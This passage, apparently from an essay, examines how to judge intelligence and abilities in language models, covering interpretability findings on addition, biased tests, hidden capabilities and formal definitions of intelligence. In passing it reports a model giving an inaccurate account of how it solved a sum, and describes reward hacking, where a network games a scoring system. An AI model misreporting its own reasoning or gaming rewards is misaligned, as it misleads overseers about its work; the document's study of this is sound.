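Block considers one way out of the dilemma, a "universal psychology" that would cover every creature with a mind. Scientists would begin with the creatures that seem to have minds and look for laws that apply to most of them. They might end up with a family of concepts resembling belief, only one of which fits humans. Block doesn't know whether such a science is possible, and he expects it would depend partly on which new creatures we found first. This is a problem if the first are LLMs, which learned from human writing. Scientists who based their psychology on humans and LLMs could mistake what we taught LLMs for something that all minds share.

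### Humans as a starting point

Millière and Rathkopf apply the charge of chauvinism to research on LLMs. Their 2024 paper, *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, distinguishes two biases. *Type-I* bias is overlooking reasons a capable model might fail a test. *Type-II* bias, which they have since renamed mechanistic chauvinism, is concluding that a model's strategy isn't general only because it differs from the human one, even when the model does as well as people or better. They write that this conclusion assumes "all cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds".

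They judge competence by how general and flexible a system's computations are. An LLM that had learned a general method for addition would therefore be competent at it, however strange the method, but one that had only memorised a huge list of sums would not, because it couldn't deal with sums missing from the list.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that a human ability should be a template for the search for intelligence in machines, not a test that machines must pass. They borrow the term *investigative kind* from the philosopher Ali Boyle for this more modest role. They are responding to the objection that humans are the only appropriate standard, because humans are the only undisputed case of thinking with language and LLMs learn from what humans write.

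*Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* (Boyle, 2023) describes a dispute over whether the program AlphaGo was creative. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, partly through a move that commentators thought no human would have played. Optimists called the move creative and compared the program's search through possible moves to human imagination. Sceptics replied that AlphaGo could play only standard Go and would fail if the rules changed slightly. Neither side disputed these facts about AlphaGo. Boyle suggests approaching such disputes by asking whether scientists would explain and predict more if they put AlphaGo's ability in the same natural kind as human creativity.

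The answer may differ from one science to another. Certain brown bears on islands off Alaska are descended from both polar bears and brown bears and can breed with either. Boyle explains that they count as polar bears in genetics but not in ecology, since they aren't adapted to life as a polar bear. "Polar bear" began as an investigative kind, a group that people presumed to belong together because of some undiscovered underlying mechanism or structure. The search for it led to two classifications, one genetic and one ecological.

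A human template may still lead researchers to notice only what resembles us. Millière and Rathkopf propose that researchers keep revising the list of abilities as they learn how LLMs work, even if this produces categories that no psychologist has needed for people. Studying the mechanisms won't necessarily end the arguments, because Boyle warns that agreeing on whether two mechanisms are the same can be just as hard as agreeing on whether two abilities are. But studying them can replace guesses about strange methods with real examples, and addition is among the simplest.

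### How language models add

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built a replacement for part of the network from *features*, units that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how the features affected one another. They then tested their findings by altering the original model's activity.

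For example, the model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital. When the researchers replaced the model's internal activity for Texas with activity for California, it answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas could not explain this, so the model must have used the state as an intermediate step. The researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside this step.

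*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that a language model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the rough size of the answer. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that makes answers ending in 5 more likely. An online review of the paper compares such features to a memorised multiplication table.

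Suppose the rough estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the nearest is 95, and any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same answer. The model needs only a rough estimate and the 100 combinations of last digits (ten possible digits for each number), whereas a list of all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would have 10,000 entries.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had probably learned to explain addition from human explanations, and learned to add in some other way. Anyone who believed the explanation would wrongly conclude that the model had used the human method.

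The two-path method should work for pairs of two-digit numbers that the model never saw in training, since the last-digit table covers them all. The last-digit path also works for longer numbers, but a rough estimate would no longer be enough. For two seven-digit numbers, the estimate would have to come within 5 of a sum in the millions. The schoolbook method works at any length, and to match it the model would have to break long numbers into parts, as people do on paper. The model may have other methods that the study missed, because Lindsey and colleagues get satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

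Other networks add by moving around a circle. In *modular addition*, numbers start again after reaching a fixed limit, as on a clock, where seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Each hour is 30° of the circle, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Together they make 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, the position of 3. A network can represent each position by the cosine and sine of its angle and combine two positions with these formulas:

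cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 240° and 210°, the formulas give 0 and 1, the cosine and sine of 90°, which is 3 o'clock. The network gets this answer without counting or carrying.

Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which this kind of method replaced memorisation. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition. The network memorised its training examples, formed a general circuit and later lost the memorised answers, which had been interfering with its performance on new sums. The circular method works for every pair of hours on a clock of one size, but learning a twelve-hour clock does not teach the network a seven-hour one.

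LLMs appear to use circles for ordinary addition too. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that GPT-J, an openly available LLM, represents numbers on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase, and combines the helices for two numbers into one for their sum. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that uses several circles at once to add 6 and 8 when finding the right month. On a circle of five, 6 is at position 1 and 8 is at position 3, so their sum is at position 4. On a circle of ten, their sum, 14, is also at position 4. Goodfire altered the model's activity along all the circles at once to check that they affected the answer.

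Circles with periods of two, five and ten can't distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, because all three numbers fall at the same positions on them. The model must therefore track size another way, such as with a larger circle or distance along a helix. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly works out a sum's approximate size and its last digit separately. Few people would add this way in their heads, but the method doesn't depend on having seen a particular sum before.

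### Is generality enough?

Millière and Rathkopf's rule is that generality matters and resemblance to humans does not. The rule works well for addition, since a memorised list of sums omits some sums and so is not general. It has trouble with Block's table, which contains a reply to anything a person could type in an hour. If generality means giving good answers across the whole range of cases, the table is completely general.

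To exclude the table, we have to ask how the system covers those cases. The last-digit features cover 10,000 sums with 100 combinations because the same few steps apply to many sums, while the table needs a separate entry for every conversation. McDermott mentions a similar proposal by the philosopher Alan Hájek and David Dowe, who also worked on the program that took IQ tests. They would require a program that passes Turing's test to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress information about the world.

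Block would say that anyone who sets such a condition on the processing concedes his point, and he doubts that compression is enough. He imagines a computer that predicts everything you would say by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body, solving the same equations over and over. He thinks it would arguably be imitating your thinking without doing any thinking itself. This example is less convincing than the table, because the computer would have to reproduce every step by which you learn and solve problems, so it is hard to say what its processing lacks. Either way, we can require a certain kind of processing without requiring the human kind.

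Generality at one task also doesn't make a system intelligent, since a pocket calculator has it and isn't intelligent. We can use the rule to judge when a strange method can count as real competence, but not to decide which competences an intelligent system must have or how they must work together.

Resemblance to humans can still be useful evidence when we don't know a system's method. Suppose a child gets twenty two-digit sums right. Her teacher can expect her to manage three-digit sums after some practice, because the teacher knows how children learn to add. The same twenty answers from an LLM don't support that prediction unless the LLM works in a similar way. But once researchers know the method, they can find its limits directly. If a system adds by carrying, for example, they can work out that its method extends to long numbers without comparing the system to people.

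However, the resemblance has to be in the method, and different methods can produce similar answers. A child who forgets to carry when adding 36 and 59 will write 85. A model with the two-path method could also answer 85 if its estimate was too low, but reminding it to carry would not help.

### Does knowing the mechanism explain the mind away?

Some critics think we already know enough about how LLMs work to dismiss claims about their minds. Vannacci, for example, argues that text prediction explains everything LLMs do. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine such arguments, which try to debunk a claim about an LLM's mind by pointing to how the LLM works or how engineers trained it. They say that if a debunking argument is meant to show that a mental explanation is unnecessary, the explanation it offers must compete with the mental one, so that we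 cannot accept both, and must be the better of the two.

Many debunking arguments fail the first condition. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained their brains, and similarly an LLM might both multiply matrices (grids of numbers) and reason. Training a system to predict text doesn't rule out reasoning either. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, so a system may learn arithmetic to predict well.

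The second condition is also hard to meet. "It just predicts the next word" is simpler than an explanation that mentions reasoning, but it fits every possible output, right or wrong, so we can't use it to predict which problems the model will solve. The hypothesis that a model can add predicts, for example, that it will get new sums right.

Other debunking arguments claim that a system's history or construction makes a mental state impossible, for example because the state requires a body. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that we seldom know what a mental state requires. One difficulty, which they call the *specificity problem*, is deciding how much of the human case to include. For example, people tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but it isn't obvious that having beliefs requires this discomfort.

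They do think some debunking arguments are plausible. An LLM trained on many human descriptions of pain would probably produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything, so its reports are poor evidence of experience. The same reasoning is much weaker against a claim that the LLM can add, because reliably getting new sums right requires some way of adding.

Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we may cautiously attribute some mental states to LLMs, such as beliefs on an undemanding account of belief, but should be much more careful about consciousness. They begin with people's widespread tendency to treat LLMs as having minds, which they count as evidence that LLMs do, though other evidence could defeat it. This starting point is weak, since people also confided in ELIZA, but their objections to the debunking arguments don't depend on it.

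Knowledge of a mechanism can still defeat a claim about a mind if it is detailed enough. If researchers found that a model answered 36 + 59 from a stored list of sums, we would have good reason to deny that it could add. Such knowledge can also support a claim, as when replacing Texas with California inside the model changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento. The description "It is only multiplying matrices" was equally true before and after that change, so we could not have used it to predict the model's answer.

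## When does failure on a test show that a machine lacks an ability?

Researchers seldom know what mechanism produced a wrong answer, so they usually have to judge a machine by its test results. Psychologists who study animals face the same difficulty. In the mirror test, a researcher marks an animal's body where the animal can see the mark only in a mirror. If the animal looks in the mirror and then touches the mark on its own body, the researcher concludes that it recognises itself.

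But an animal that ignores the mark may simply not care about it, as Millière and Rathkopf point out. People generally do care about a smear on their forehead, so they can easily overlook that the test depends on caring. Researchers can check for this by putting a similar mark on the animal's paw. If the animal ignores a mark that it can see directly, its failure with the mirror is very little evidence about whether it recognises itself.

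### An inflated picture of humans

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, describes unfair comparisons in which children sat on a familiar adult's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers behind Plexiglas. He thinks researchers overlook such differences partly because of *anthropofabulation*, which combines a human-centred definition of a mental ability with an exaggerated view of how well humans exercise it. He accepts that a human-centred definition is sometimes appropriate but considers the exaggeration always a mistake. He finds it in four common criticisms of deep (many-layered) neural networks.

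Critics complain that deep neural networks need far too much data. AlphaGo trained on more than 160,000 recorded games of Go and then played over 100 million against itself, whereas its opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that we undercount human experience. He would count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as tens of thousands of examples, where common sense would count one. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, or 6,000 to 7,200 in ten minutes, and the brain replays experiences during sleep.

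This reply works better for toys than for Go. Each of Lee's games would have to count as about 2,000 games to match the number AlphaGo played against itself, and Lee could not get thousands of new views of a position by turning the board around. Still, a machine can need more practice than a person to acquire an ability and have that ability afterwards.

Another complaint is that networks are brittle. In a famous example, a network labelled a picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change too small for people to notice. Networks also confidently label images that look meaningless to us. Buckner describes an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people had to choose labels for such images from a list, and could predict the network's choices with high accuracy. The network always had to choose a label, while people can usually say that a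 picture doesn't look like anything. Other researchers found that removing the features that made networks vulnerable also made them worse at recognising ordinary pictures, so the networks may have been using real patterns that people miss. Such errors could still be dangerous, for example if a sticker made a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.

Buckner answers the complaint that networks are opaque by pointing out how badly people explain their own decisions. In experiments on *choice blindness*, participants choose one option and are secretly given another. Most readily give reasons for a choice they never made. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying a digit was wrong in a rather similar way.

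Finally, critics say that networks exploit the scoring system instead of learning the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. One network, trained to score points in a boat-racing game, drove in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. Buckner compares it to people who spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues in the game *Fallout 4* because each statue earned a few points. We blame the game's design for this and don't conclude that the players misunderstood the game. But we have other evidence that they understood it, since they could presumably go back to playing normally. We would need similar evidence before drawing the same conclusion about the network.

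Buckner argues that a weakness humans share can't show that a machine lacks something humans have. He does not claim to have shown that these networks think as we do, and he sets aside other criticisms, such as that networks cannot tell causes from correlations.

### What can hide an ability

Type-I bias, or auxiliary oversight, means treating failure as proof of inability and so ignoring *auxiliary factors*, which are things other than the ability being tested that raise or lower a test result. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds that can lower an LLM's results:

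- *Auxiliary task demands* are things that a test requires in addition to the ability in question, such as understanding an unusual instruction.
- *Computational bottlenecks* limit how much processing a model can do before it answers.
- *Mechanistic interference* occurs when one process in a network disrupts another that could have solved the problem.

The network whose memorised sums got in the way of its general method for modular addition is an example of interference. As an example of a bottleneck, Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as researchers allow. It was given a text about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks".

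In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrow an idea from research on children, that the demands of a task can hide an ability. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, before they can say it. A researcher who accepted only spoken answers would wrongly conclude that they understood no words.

Hu and Frank gave 13 openly available LLMs, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, more and less demanding versions of the same tests. One problem says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the demanding version, the model had to write down the price of the coat, which is $1.50. In the less demanding version, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to $1.50 and to the tempting wrong answer, $3. To test grammar, they either asked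 the model which of two sentences was more grammatical or compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences. They also tested the models on predicting the last word of a passage and on analogies between patterns of digits.

They expected the extra demands to reduce weaker models' performance more. For three of the four abilities, they measured the reduction in *log odds*, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the proportion of correct answers. If a small model gets 60% right on the easier version and 20% on the demanding one, its log odds fall by 0.41 − (−1.39), or about 1.8. If a larger model gets 90% and 80%, its log odds fall by only about 0.8.

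In three of the four areas, this difference shrank significantly as models got larger. The exception was problems like the one about the coat. The difference also hardly changed with size in the Pythia family of models. When Hu and Frank followed a single model through its training, it showed its ability earlier on the less demanding tests of analogy and word prediction.

One objection is that choosing between two answers is easier because somebody has already ruled out the others. Hu and Frank reply that a less demanding test can isolate the ability better without being more lenient. For example, larger numbers make the arithmetic in a test harder, while putting the same sum in a story adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic. The reply is convincing for grammar, since people can speak grammatically without being able to judge sentences in the abstract. It is less convincing for the problem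 about the price of the coat, because much of what we want to test is the ability to work out an answer that nobody has suggested.

Tests of understanding other people's false beliefs raise the same issue. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an LLM without further training may be unable to answer such a test in the required format, yet show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different endings. Whether this counts as success depends on our purpose, since the result may interest a psychologist but is of little use to someone who needs the model to reply.

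### Practice for people, none for machines

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", a reader has to match "man" with "holds" and "keys" with "are". Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, tested this ability in eight language models built on the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. They compared the probabilities the models gave to the right and wrong verb forms.

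The English models almost always chose the correct form of the inner verb in short sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are red". Adding three words, such as "near the cabinet", made them do worse than guessing in the hardest condition, where the inner noun was singular and the other two were plural. People in an earlier experiment had done better than guessing, so Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models' grasp of grammar was brittle compared with ours.

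However, the people had completed 40 practice trials and learned after every trial whether they had answered correctly, while the models had received no examples or instructions. *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) therefore tested Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with and without examples. Without examples, it too did worse than guessing in two conditions. After two correct sentences, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy", it made fewer errors than people in every condition. After eight, its error rate was below 10% in every condition. A model a tenth of its size also outperformed the people.

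To check whether the examples had taught Chinchilla grammar it lacked, Lampinen tried eight examples without any nested sentences. The model still did much better than people in the hardest condition. He thinks the examples mainly showed the model that correct sentences were wanted. Models learn from internet text full of jokes and bad grammar, and he compares testing them without any context to shouting a question at a stranger in the street.

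Lampinen also reanalysed the human results. When people first saw the hardest sentences after practising, they seemed to do no better than guessing, though we can't be sure with only 55 participants who each saw this type of sentence five times. It would be unfair to treat their errors as slips and the models' errors as ignorance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives this double standard as an example of anthropofabulation.

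The experiment doesn't prove that Chinchilla knew grammar better than people, because the people looked for mistakes in Italian sentences while the model continued English ones. Comparing Chinchilla with itself avoids this problem. It failed without examples and succeeded with two, so its failure wasn't due to an inability to match nouns with verbs. These results come from older models, such as GPT-2 (2019), which Lakretz and colleagues used, and Chinchilla (2022), but a tester could mistake failure for inability with any model.

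### Dots between question and answer

LLMs read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a model that must answer immediately can do only a limited amount of computation. It can do more by writing out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, and using them. Researchers have also studied whether meaningless extra tokens, such as a row of dots, help a model.

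In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues trained small networks to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. One experiment used lists of 14 items, which contain 364 groups of three. They report that networks with 34 million parameters learned the task when filler tokens came between the list and the answer, but failed without filler, even after five times as many passes through the training data. The researchers then froze most of a successful network and retrained only its final attention layer to answer after less filler. The retrained network was more accurate with more filler, which suggests that the original had been doing useful computation at the filler positions.

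This doesn't show that the networks without filler had a hidden ability, because they had never learned the task. Experiments on already trained LLMs are more relevant. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler made such models more accurate on four kinds of task, but only when it came between the question and the answer. These models process text from left to right, so they can't use filler that comes before a question to work on it. If filler helped merely by making the prompt look different, its position should have mattered less.

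*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that adding filler tokens improved scores on multiple-choice questions by up to 12 percentage points. Smaller, weaker models again tended to benefit most. But most of the models did much worse with more than 64 tokens of one kind of filler, so adding tokens can also introduce an obstacle.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic without letting them write out their working. Many did better when filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 100, came before the answer, although one, GLM-5, showed no significant improvement. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right without filler and 100% with it. Testing without filler can hide much of a weaker model's ability, but it makes hardly any difference to GPT-5.5 on this task.

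### New alphabets and taller towers

Two disputes show how hard it can be to decide whether an obstacle explains a failure. The first began in 2023, when Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or exceeded average human performance on several kinds of analogy. In one kind, the solver learns that *abc* changes to *abd* and has to make the same change to *pqrs*. The expected answer is *pqrt*.

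Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis suspected that GPT models relied on the familiar order of the alphabet to solve letter analogies. They gave people and models versions in which some letters were out of order or symbols replaced the letters. For example, if *c* and *h* swap places, the alphabet begins *a b h d e f g c i j*, so if *abh* changes to *abd*, then *fgc* should change to *fgi*. Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that people did about as well on these problems as on the originals, while the GPT models did substantially worse. She and Lewis concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

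Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems require counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which LLMs of the time did badly. They reported that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code could solve the problems. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to keep track of positions but can easily look back at the alphabet, so the same demand may be harder for an LLM to meet.

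A model that runs code to count letters still has to find the analogy, for example by working out that the last letter moves one place forward. This supports Webb's explanation of the letter problems. However, Lewis and Mitchell also altered analogies between patterns of digits and between stories, and in most cases the models' performance again fell more than people's. Difficulty counting letters can't explain why a model does worse on a reworded story, so Webb's reply may explain one of the failures but not the others. These results are for GPT-3 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken.

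In June 2025, a similar dispute began over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by researchers at Apple. They tested *reasoning models*, LLMs trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, on puzzles that could be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves: 31 for five discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

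The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, though they had room for more. The researchers took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. He objected that the test required a complete list of moves and that long lists would exceed the models' output limits. When he asked instead for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote one. He also pointed out that some of the larger puzzles in another set, about crossing a river by boat, had no solution, so failing them didn't show that a model lacked an ability.

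He was clearly right about the impossible puzzles, but the output limit explains less than he suggested. Suppose each move takes ten tokens and a model can write 64,000. A list of moves for ten discs needs only about 10,000 tokens, and the list doesn't exceed the limit until 13 discs, when it needs about 82,000. But the models were already failing at ten discs. One model also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Writing a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could probably do it from memory.

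Even so, failing to list 1,023 moves is poor evidence that a model can't reason. If it has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, it will complete the whole list correctly only about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36). Most people would make a mistake somewhere too. The test measured reliability over many steps as well as understanding of the puzzle. The broader suggestion that such models can't reason through hard problems looks much weaker now that OpenAI's AI has solved major open problems in mathematics.

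### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Machines can also succeed at a test without having the ability it is supposed to measure. Mitchell's classic example is Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. But the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans could answer only when he could see the questioner's face and the questioner knew the answer. He had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed.

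An LLM may have seen the test questions, or ones similar enough to supply the answers, in training. It may also use a *shortcut*, an accidental pattern in the questions that points to the right answer. Researchers can look for these problems by changing details that shouldn't matter. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 LLMs in which changing the order of the multiple-choice answers could affect performance.

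In her essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell describes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. Researchers at Apple added that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, which does not change the total. All the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant additions like this. The models' scores on the original problems had therefore overstated how well they could decide what to calculate.

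Mitchell's own group looked at the reasons behind right answers. They used ConceptARC, a simpler version of the well-known ARC test. OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on ARC. In both tests, the solver sees how some coloured grids change and makes the same change to a new grid. The researchers asked o3, two other reasoning models and people to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When they got the grid right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models.

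Not all of the other 30% were mistakes. The models received each grid as numbers standing for colours, and some of their rules fitted the examples but weren't the intended ones. Rejecting a rule just because people wouldn't have thought of it would be mechanistic chauvinism. We would have to test whether the rule still works on new grids. Other rules didn't fit the examples, so the models got those grids right partly by luck.

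When the models received pictures instead of numbers, they sometimes did the opposite, stating the intended rule but producing the wrong grid, for example because they had misjudged its dimensions. Accuracy alone could therefore overestimate the models' abstract reasoning when they worked from numbers and underestimate it when they worked from pictures.

Mitchell published six principles for better tests in *AI Magazine* in 2026. In brief, she recommends that researchers:

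- watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines
- use control experiments to test other explanations of a result
- vary the questions to see whether success carries over
- investigate how a system reaches its answers
- ask whether a failure reflects the ability or some unrelated demand
- study errors, and publish results that don't support their hypothesis

Mitchell illustrates the use of controls with a 2007 experiment in which infants watched a puppet try to climb a hill while a second puppet helped it up and a third pushed it down. Nearly all the infants reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kind behaviour. Another group of researchers noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only after it had been helped. When it bounced in both scenes, the infants showed no preference. The first group challenged this result, and in 2024 a larger study across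 37 laboratories found no significant preference for helpers. Mitchell thinks AI researchers rarely test one another's explanations this persistently.

Her first principle warns against only one kind of bias. Buckner's examples suggest adding that researchers should find out how well people actually perform before using them as the standard.

### When should we accept an excuse?

There is a danger in all this talk of hidden abilities. Whenever a model fails, someone can say that it would have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or a different format. Lampinen mentions the criticism that claims about competence are essentially unfalsifiable for this reason. We can avoid the problem by accepting an auxiliary factor as an excuse only if it meets two conditions:

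1. We can test for the factor independently, without relying on the failure it is supposed to explain.
2. Removing the factor restores performance, without supplying the ability that we wanted to test.

Marking the animal's paw meets the first condition, because it shows without a mirror whether the animal cares about marks. Lampinen's experiment meets the second. Two example sentences restored Chinchilla's performance, and examples without nesting also helped, so the examples didn't help simply by showing Chinchilla the grammar it needed. We can check whether help is supplying the ability by giving the same help to a system that we know lacks it. If that system also succeeds, its success is probably due to the help.

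The kiwi problem shows why the second condition needs its final clause. Deleting the remark about small kiwis may well restore a model's performance. But deciding which facts matter is part of solving a word problem, so deleting the remark does part of the task for the model. If we wanted to test only addition, the remark would be an auxiliary factor. Millière and Rathkopf similarly require that an auxiliary demand be conceptually independent of the ability under test. People therefore have to say which ability they are testing before they argue about whether a failure should be excused.

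If removing the factor doesn't restore performance, that factor alone doesn't explain the failure, though this doesn't prove that the ability is missing. Two obstacles may be present at once, as when a child neither understands the question nor knows how to mark the answer sheet. Somebody who suspects this can remove both and test again, but they can't reasonably keep naming new obstacles without testing any of them. Each time we remove a plausible obstacle and the model still fails, we have more reason to think that it lacks the ability.

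Suppose a defender of the theorem-prover says that it can follow a rope but can't see the drawing clearly. We could test its vision separately by asking which strand is on top at a marked crossing. Then we could replace the drawing with a written list of short pieces of rope, in random order, with a note of which pieces join. The theorem-prover would still have to trace the path from one end to the other. If it now named the right peg, we could blame its vision for the original failure. If it still named the wrong one, and did so again on other ropes with plenty of room to write down its working, we could no longer blame its vision.

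## Can intelligence be defined without reference to humans?

Anyone testing a machine has to choose which abilities to test, and people tend to choose abilities they have themselves. A definition that covered every possible task would seem to make this choice unnecessary. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence this way in an equation, and other researchers have since tried to turn it into a test that both people and machines could take.

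### From psychologists' definitions to an equation

The two computer scientists began with humans, collecting definitions of intelligence written mostly by psychologists, such as the capacity to profit by experience and the ability to adapt to relatively new situations. They concluded that the definitions shared the idea of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their concept is therefore human-centred in origin. But under it, reasoning, planning and the other abilities on psychologists' lists matter only as ways of achieving goals, and another kind of agent might achieve goals through abilities no human has.

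To make this exact, Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns sending each other signals. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess. The player could be a computer program or a person pressing buttons.

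The reward replaces instructions. Nobody can explain a trick to a dog in words, so trainers use treats, and Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that every machine understands language. They define an agent's *universal intelligence*, written with the Greek letter upsilon, as follows:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, described only by the actions it takes after each possible history of signals.
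- μ is an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer program could produce.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of program.

The total reward V depends on how much weight early rewards get. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 on every turn, while another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 each time, and then earns 1 on every turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by admitting only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Rewards in such an environment must eventually shrink or stop, so the environment determines how long exploring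 is worthwhile.

K is called *Kolmogorov complexity*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. For a long, irregular string, there is usually no program much shorter than the string itself that can print it.

The weights favour simple environments because of *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, though the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives those four numbers, followed by 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average if simple environments count for more.

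An intelligent agent may still do badly in a particular case. In Legg and Hutter's example, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and offers them to you one at a time, giving you each note when you say yes. By the thirteenth note, yes is plainly the intelligent answer, even if he secretly plans to shoot anyone who accepts that one. The example distinguishes intelligence from luck and explains why they average an agent's performance over many environments.

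### What the equation leaves out

No term in the equation refers to brains, bodies or human tasks. π could be an octopus, a person or a program without a body, and an environment could be a game of chess, a stream of sonar signals or a pattern no human would care about. The score is not a percentage of human performance, and Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric".

They suggest that humans might not score much higher on it than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, would score very low because it can only play chess, which is a tiny part of the total. A crude program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation would score higher. A program that plans two steps ahead would do better still. On a playground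 slide, for example, it would give up a small reward for resting at the bottom to climb up and earn a larger one for sliding down.

*AIXI*, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones a higher probability, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody could build it, because no computer could carry out the calculation.

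### Two languages, two rankings

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Computer scientists call the idealised computer that runs the programs the *reference machine*, and choosing one amounts to choosing a programming language. To see why the choice matters, suppose there are only three environments, with these invented figures:

| | Coin game | Maze | Card game |
|---|---|---|---|
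| Agent A's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent B's expected reward | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Program length in language 1 | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits |
| Program length in language 2 | 6 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |

In language 1, the weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64, so the scores are:

A: 0.9/4 + 0.2/16 + 0.2/64 = 0.241

B: 0.3/4 + 0.8/16 + 0.8/64 = 0.138

In language 2, the coin game and the card game exchange weights:

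A: 0.9/64 + 0.2/16 + 0.2/4 = 0.077

B: 0.3/64 + 0.8/16 + 0.8/4 = 0.255

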